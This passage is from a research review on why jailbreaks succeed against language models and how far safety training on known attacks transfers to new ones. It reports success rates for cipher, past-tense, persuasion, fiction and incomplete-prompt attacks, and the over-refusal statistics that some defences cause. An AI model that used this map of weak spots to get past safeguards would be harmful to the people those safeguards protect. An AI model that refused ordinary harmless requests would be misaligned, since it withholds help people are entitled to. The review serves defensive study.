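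However, activations can form a separate cluster without being unusual. Activations that lead to compliance should differ from those that lead to refusal, no matter how common the prompt is. A blank image also adds no obvious concept that would be rare alongside the request.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found less orderly groups in Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted seven families of attack alongside four sets of harmless prompts. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with the harmless prompts, including ones that only sound dangerous. But the plots show only three of the 4,096 dimensions, and groups that overlap in those three may be far apart in the others. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots cannot show whether the attacks share a direction. A classifier can use whichever dimensions separate the groups best, so both findings could be true of the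 same activations.

### Unusual compared with what?

The choice of harmless prompts can determine the result. Suppose jailbreaks average 300 words and harmless questions average 15. A detector that measured only length would separate them almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance if the harmless prompts were 300-word role-play games.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) showed how large this effect can be. They used activations from a middle layer to estimate a model's uncertainty about the next token at each point in a prompt, then measured how consistently that uncertainty rose or fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, this trend separated harmful prompts from everyday harmless ones with an average AUC of 0.941. With harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the AUC fell to 0.348. An AUC below 0.5 means the ranking had reversed, and here a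 random harmless prompt looked more "harmful" than a random harmful one about 65% of the time.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They used plain harmful requests from standard collections and did not check whether any model complied, so their result is about detection, not why jailbreaks work. Any study that compares elaborate attacks with everyday questions has the same problem, because the two differ in format as well as harmfulness. Even with matched formats, explaining why attacks succeed would require comparing attacks that worked with similar ones that failed.

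Sorokoletova and colleagues made nearly that comparison for poetry. A classifier using the model's attention patterns, which describe how much each new token draws on earlier ones, distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within each format, it predicted whether the model would answer unsafely with only about 66% accuracy. The model clearly processed verse differently from prose, but that difference did little to predict which poems would succeed as jailbreaks. Parts of the network other than attention may predict this better.

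### The count that is missing

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, came closer to measuring unusual concepts. They used sparse autoencoders to list the features active in a prompt, and found that successful jailbreaks, like text with typing errors, activate more features than normal. Their score for unusualness adds the error in reconstructing the activations to a sum over features:

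Σ z_i × log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples in which it is active. At strength 1, a feature active in 10% of examples adds about 2.2 to the sum, while one active in 0.1% adds about 6.9. Two features that are each active in 10% of examples add 4.4 together at strength 1, however often they occur together. The sum therefore reflects how rare the individual features are, but not how rare their combination is. The reconstruction error might rise for an unusual combination, but it could also rise for many other reasons.

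Typing errors also make an input unusual, but they can reduce a model's accuracy, while a successful jailbreak leaves most of the model's ability intact. When Suresh and colleagues misspelled 5% of the words in exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

Improbable wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak. Past-tense and hypothetical questions worked with ordinary wording. The old suffixes were improbable text, but they failed on GPT-4o. Fixed disguises such as ciphers also almost never worked on the recent Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Improbable wording can still help, as it did against Llama 2 7B.

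The evidence on activations is less conclusive. Some attacks overlap with harmless prompts in the plots, which suggests that a jailbreak need not be far from ordinary inputs, but the two might separate when all dimensions are included. Harmless prompts can also produce activations similar to those of harmful ones, so an unusual activation pattern is not enough to identify an attack.

Testing whether jailbreaks work by combining rarely paired concepts would require counting how often an attack's framing and topic occur together in the attacked model's training data, then comparing that count with the attack's success rate. None of these studies included that comparison. Boreiko and colleagues counted neighboring tokens in a public collection of text, and Suresh and colleagues measured how often individual features occur.

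The missing count could be made for at least some models. Dolma, the source of Boreiko and colleagues' trillion tokens, was built to pretrain the open OLMo models. Researchers could label a sample of its documents by style and topic, compute the co-occurrence ratio for many pairings, and send OLMo harmful and harmless requests in each pairing. They would need to hold constant the frequency of each style and topic, how well safety training covered each pairing, the length of the prompts, and how much alarming vocabulary remains. If OLMo still complied with harmful requests more often as the ratio fell, that would be the first direct support for the combination account.

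## Does safety training on known attacks carry over to new ones?

Developers can train a model on every jailbreak they know about, but attackers keep inventing new ones. How well the training carries over to new jailbreaks is also evidence about why jailbreaks work, because the three accounts predict different patterns.

The coverage account predicts that training on more kinds of attack will protect against similar unseen ones, while more examples of a kind the model already refuses will add little. The combination account predicts that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in role-play and in cipher separately will still fail when a prompt uses both, at least if the two rarely appear together in pretraining data. Under the interference account, teaching a model to refuse particular prompts doesn't remove the cause, so the gains should last only if training changes how features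 overlap or how the model uses them, or if a separate check catches the failures.

Researchers often report results on "held-out" attacks, but the term can mean new requests that use an attack method the model saw in training. Testing whether a model can resist new kinds of attack requires a method that was absent from training.

### Training on plain requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained two Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 plain harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then tested the models on four kinds of attack that were not in the training data. They also used the same harmful requests to train versions that reason about a request before answering. The table gives attack success rates.

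| Test | 8B, refusal only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusal only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates shared online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Pretended cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Refusal training alone worked almost perfectly on plain requests but badly on everything else. More of the same data did not reliably help. Moving from a smaller training set (800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests) to the full set cut the success rate of past-tense attacks on the 8B model from 66% to 50%, but raised that of the shared templates from 31.5% to 45.5%. Under the coverage account, adding data without adding variety should help little. But the share of harmful requests in the training data also fell from 24% to 14%, which may have made the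 model more likely to comply.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models had the knowledge to resist these attacks but failed to use it. When they sampled 64 replies from the 8B model and counted an attack as successful only if none was safe, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 92% to 32%. This test is lenient, because a model that refuses only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries. The result shows that the model could still refuse, but not that it reliably recognized the harm.

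### Training on one attack or several

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single attacks with training on a mix of attacks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers identified the experts that successful jailbreaks activated more often than plain requests did, and trained only those experts to refuse. They also trained the router to treat disguised requests more like plain ones.

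They then tested the small model OLMoE on requests from a separate collection. Each score below is the share of replies that a judge model rated harmless, so higher is safer.

| Attack used in training | Disguised text | Nested fiction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Disguised text | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Nested fiction | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
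| All three | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The scores of 0.87 to 0.99 after mixed training show that the model can apply what it learned to new requests, but not that it can resist new attacks, because it had trained on all three. The results from training on a single attack do test this, and they are mixed. Training on persuasion helped against the other two attacks, but training on either of those did almost nothing against persuasion.

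Transfer looks weaker still in the main experiment, which used new requests from the same collection as the training data. In twelve cases across OLMoE and a larger Qwen model, the test attack differed from the single training attack. The score rose in six of these cases and fell in six, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of "consistent improvements" on unseen methods.

This pattern fits the coverage account, in which protection depends on how closely a new attack resembles the training data. It provides little evidence for or against the combination account, because no test prompt in these comparisons combined two of the attacks.

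### Incomplete prompts

Training can make some unseen attacks more effective. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) studied harmful questions that break off mid-sentence and lead into an answer, for example by opening a list. Models tended to finish the sentence before refusing, and often wrote something harmful in doing so. Unfinished sentences are common in pretraining text, so they are probably unusual only in safety training.

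The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse immediately, using 1,000 incomplete prompts with three kinds of ending. The training clearly helped with only one of the three. The model became more vulnerable to most of the endings it had not been trained on, giving more harmful replies and refusing later, though it improved on one. Most of these changes were small.

Kim and colleagues think the model learned to recognize one distinctive phrase instead of the harmful continuation it introduced. A lack of coverage would then explain the poor transfer. But it explains less well why two endings barely improved even though they were included in training, especially since a modest number of past-tense examples had been enough to stop the past-tense attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Competing objectives may be a better explanation for those two endings, because refusing in the middle of a sentence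 goes against what the model learned about how sentences continue. The same training increased harmful output from Qwen3-4B, which usually avoids harm by reinterpreting a request instead of openly refusing it.

However, before the extra training, leaving a prompt incomplete made little difference to Llama in ordinary chat. With the usual chat formatting, the model gave harmful replies to 18.2% of incomplete prompts and 16.7% of complete ones. Without the formatting, the rates were 57.9% and 32.9%. The researchers also counted any reply with a harmfulness score above zero as a successful attack.

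### Teaching the model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training tries to avoid learning each attack separately. It uses the model's own good behavior on plain requests as the standard for disguised ones:

1. Choose a harmful request that the model refuses when someone asks plainly.
2. Add a disguise that makes the same model comply.
3. Record the model's reply to the plain request.
4. Train the model to give that reply to the disguised request.

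Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied consistency training to Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test included both attack types the model had trained on and types it had not, so the result does not show how well the training carries over to new attacks.

Training on recorded replies has a weakness, which is that the model never practices on its own mistakes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes this. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own reply to the disguised request. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees only the plain request and judges how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. Each token gets the score

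log P(token | disguised request, student) − log P(token | plain request, teacher)

where both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. Training lowers the average score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student would open with agreement 80% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time, while the teacher would do so 1% and 99% of the time. Agreement scores ln(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4, and refusal scores ln(0.20/0.99), or about −1.6. The student therefore learns to agree less and refuse more, and the teacher keeps correcting it as its replies change.

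The researchers trained three small models on 100 harmful requests in role-play or other invented scenarios. They then trained a separate attacking model against each, and gave it eight sessions of up to five attempts on each of 83 new requests. It eventually succeeded on 94% to 100% of the requests against the original models. The table gives its success rates after each kind of consistency training.

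| Model | Recorded replies | Student's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% |

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* gives other averages for the older method, ranging from 5% to 13%, but the newer method does better in each case.

This is some evidence against the combination account. The attacking model could make up to 3,320 attempts on each target, and many of them must have paired a topic and a scenario that the target had never seen together. If unfamiliar pairings were enough to defeat refusal, more than one request should have gotten through. But every training attack was role-play or a similar scenario, and the attacking model started from examples of the same kind. The experiment did not test ciphers, machine-made suffixes or mixtures of different techniques. A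 model that refused all fiction about crime would do just as well on this test.

The gains also came with a larger loss of accuracy on other tasks than the title suggests. On Qwen3-8B, training on the student's own replies lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 57.1% to 37.9%, and on mathematics from 80.8% to 59.2%. The same method did far less damage to gpt-oss-20b, whose mathematics score fell from 90.6% to 88.4%. Training on recorded replies lowered that score to 6.8%.

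Consistency training depends on the model behaving well on the plain request. If the model doesn't, the method can teach it to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

### Training the model to reason first

The reasoning models in the first table resisted unseen attacks much better than the refusal-only models, although neither kind had trained on disguised requests. This is evidence against a strict coverage account, in which only the range of training inputs matters. Training that changed what the model did with an input was enough to reduce the pretended cipher's success rate from 58% to zero on the 8B model.

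A model that reasons before answering can recover signs of harm that a disguise has hidden. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which o1 decodes an encoded request in its reasoning, recognizes an attempt to evade the police, and refuses. To train this behavior, OpenAI first had a model answer prompts that included the relevant safety policy. It then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting reasoning and answers, so that the model had to recall the policy itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that was given the policy.

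OpenAI reports strong generalization to scenarios outside the safety training data, but its announcement gives no figures for this claim. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are more informative about transfer, and they also show a limit. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request still succeeded 68% of the time on their 8B reasoning model and 58% on the 70B one. Adding an instruction about invented roles and scenarios reduced these rates to 14% and 4%, but the researchers wrote the instruction after seeing how the attacks worked.

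In another OpenAI experiment, using reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic conversations made models harder to steer toward harmful behavior with adversarial prompts. This fits the idea that role-play jailbreaks work by changing which character replies. If they do, strengthening the Assistant's character should help against many different prompts.

### Does the training repair the weakness?

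If interference causes jailbreaks, training might hide the problem without removing it. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMoE, though it involved routing. After they trained all the model's parameters to refuse, it gave harmless replies to at least 99% of the attacks. When they forced it to use its original routing while it read the prompt, the rate of harmless replies fell to between 54% and 61%. Apparently, much of what the model had learned was to route attacks around the vulnerable experts. An attack designed to exploit the routing succeeded 60% of the time on the fully trained model, but only 12% of the time on a version whose vulnerable experts they had retrained.

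A determined attacker can undo this repair. That does not show that the original weakness came from overlapping features, because an expert could be vulnerable just from a lack of training.

Results from methods that act directly on activations give the interference account some support. Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with two such methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Persuasion attacks succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, but only 2% to 4% after training that disrupted harmful activations or taught the model to withstand changes to them. In plots of the activations, attacks overlapped with harmless requests when the model had been trained only on refusals, but were separate from them after training with any of the three methods. Better coverage could also produce that separation, and the researchers did not measure whether the directions of individual features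 changed.

Consistency training gives a less favorable result. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to have the same activations for a disguised request as for the plain one, over the final tokens the two prompts share. On Gemini, average attack success was 38.1% after this training, compared with 5.7% when they trained the model to match its replies instead. In a separate experiment on sycophancy (a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinions), training on replies improved behavior but moved the two sets of activations further apart. So a model can learn to respond to a disguised prompt as it would to the plain one without representing the two alike.

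### New attacks as recombinations

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) describes new attacks as recombinations of known skills. If that is right, and training on those skills also protects against their combinations, developers may not need to anticipate every new jailbreak. But this idea does not by itself support the claim that jailbreaks work by combining concepts models rarely see together, because an attack can combine several known skills and succeed through only one of them.

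An experiment could test this with ten techniques, which form 45 pairs. Researchers would train one model to refuse harmful requests that use each technique alone, and another on the same number of examples that also include about half of the pairs. They would then test both models on the remaining pairs. If the first model did as well as the second, training on single techniques would be enough. If it did worse, the combination account would also predict that its failures cluster in pairs that are rare in pretraining data. The coverage account would predict no such pattern once the researchers had matched the pairs for difficulty and resemblance to the training data.

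### Classifiers and their cost

Developers can also add separate classifiers that check the user's request or the model's reply. A classifier that checks the reply may catch usable instructions for something dangerous whether the model failed because of poor coverage, a rare combination or interference, since the instructions have to appear in the reply in each case.

For the same reason, we cannot tell from a classifier's success which of the three accounts is true. FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks against two well-defended systems, for example, is compatible with all of them. A classifier's errors are also not always independent of the model's. Suppose a model fails on 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 10% of harmful replies. If the errors are independent, 1% of attacks get through. If the classifier misses exactly the replies produced by attacks that fool the model, all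 10% get through. The errors may coincide when replies are encoded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, missed most of the harm in encoded replies when it checked another copy of itself.

Classifiers also block harmless requests. When few requests are harmful, even a low error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches them all but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 5,000 harmless requests, or 98% of everything it blocked.

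Safety training also makes models refuse more harmless requests. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on all three attacks raised the Qwen model's refusal rate for harmless but sensitive requests from 5% to 24%, while training all the parameters raised refusal rates to between 50% and 97%. Gemini answered 75.5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after consistency training on replies, compared with 88.3% after the weaker training on activations. Reasoning seems to have a smaller effect. On a similar test, Wang and colleagues' reasoning model scored 92%, against 95% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

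Mistaken refusals also limit what researchers can learn about the cause of jailbreaks by testing whether safety training carries over to new attacks. As with encoded requests, a model that refuses anything odd would resist many new attacks without getting any better at recognizing harm, so researchers should compare defenses at the same rate of mistaken refusals.
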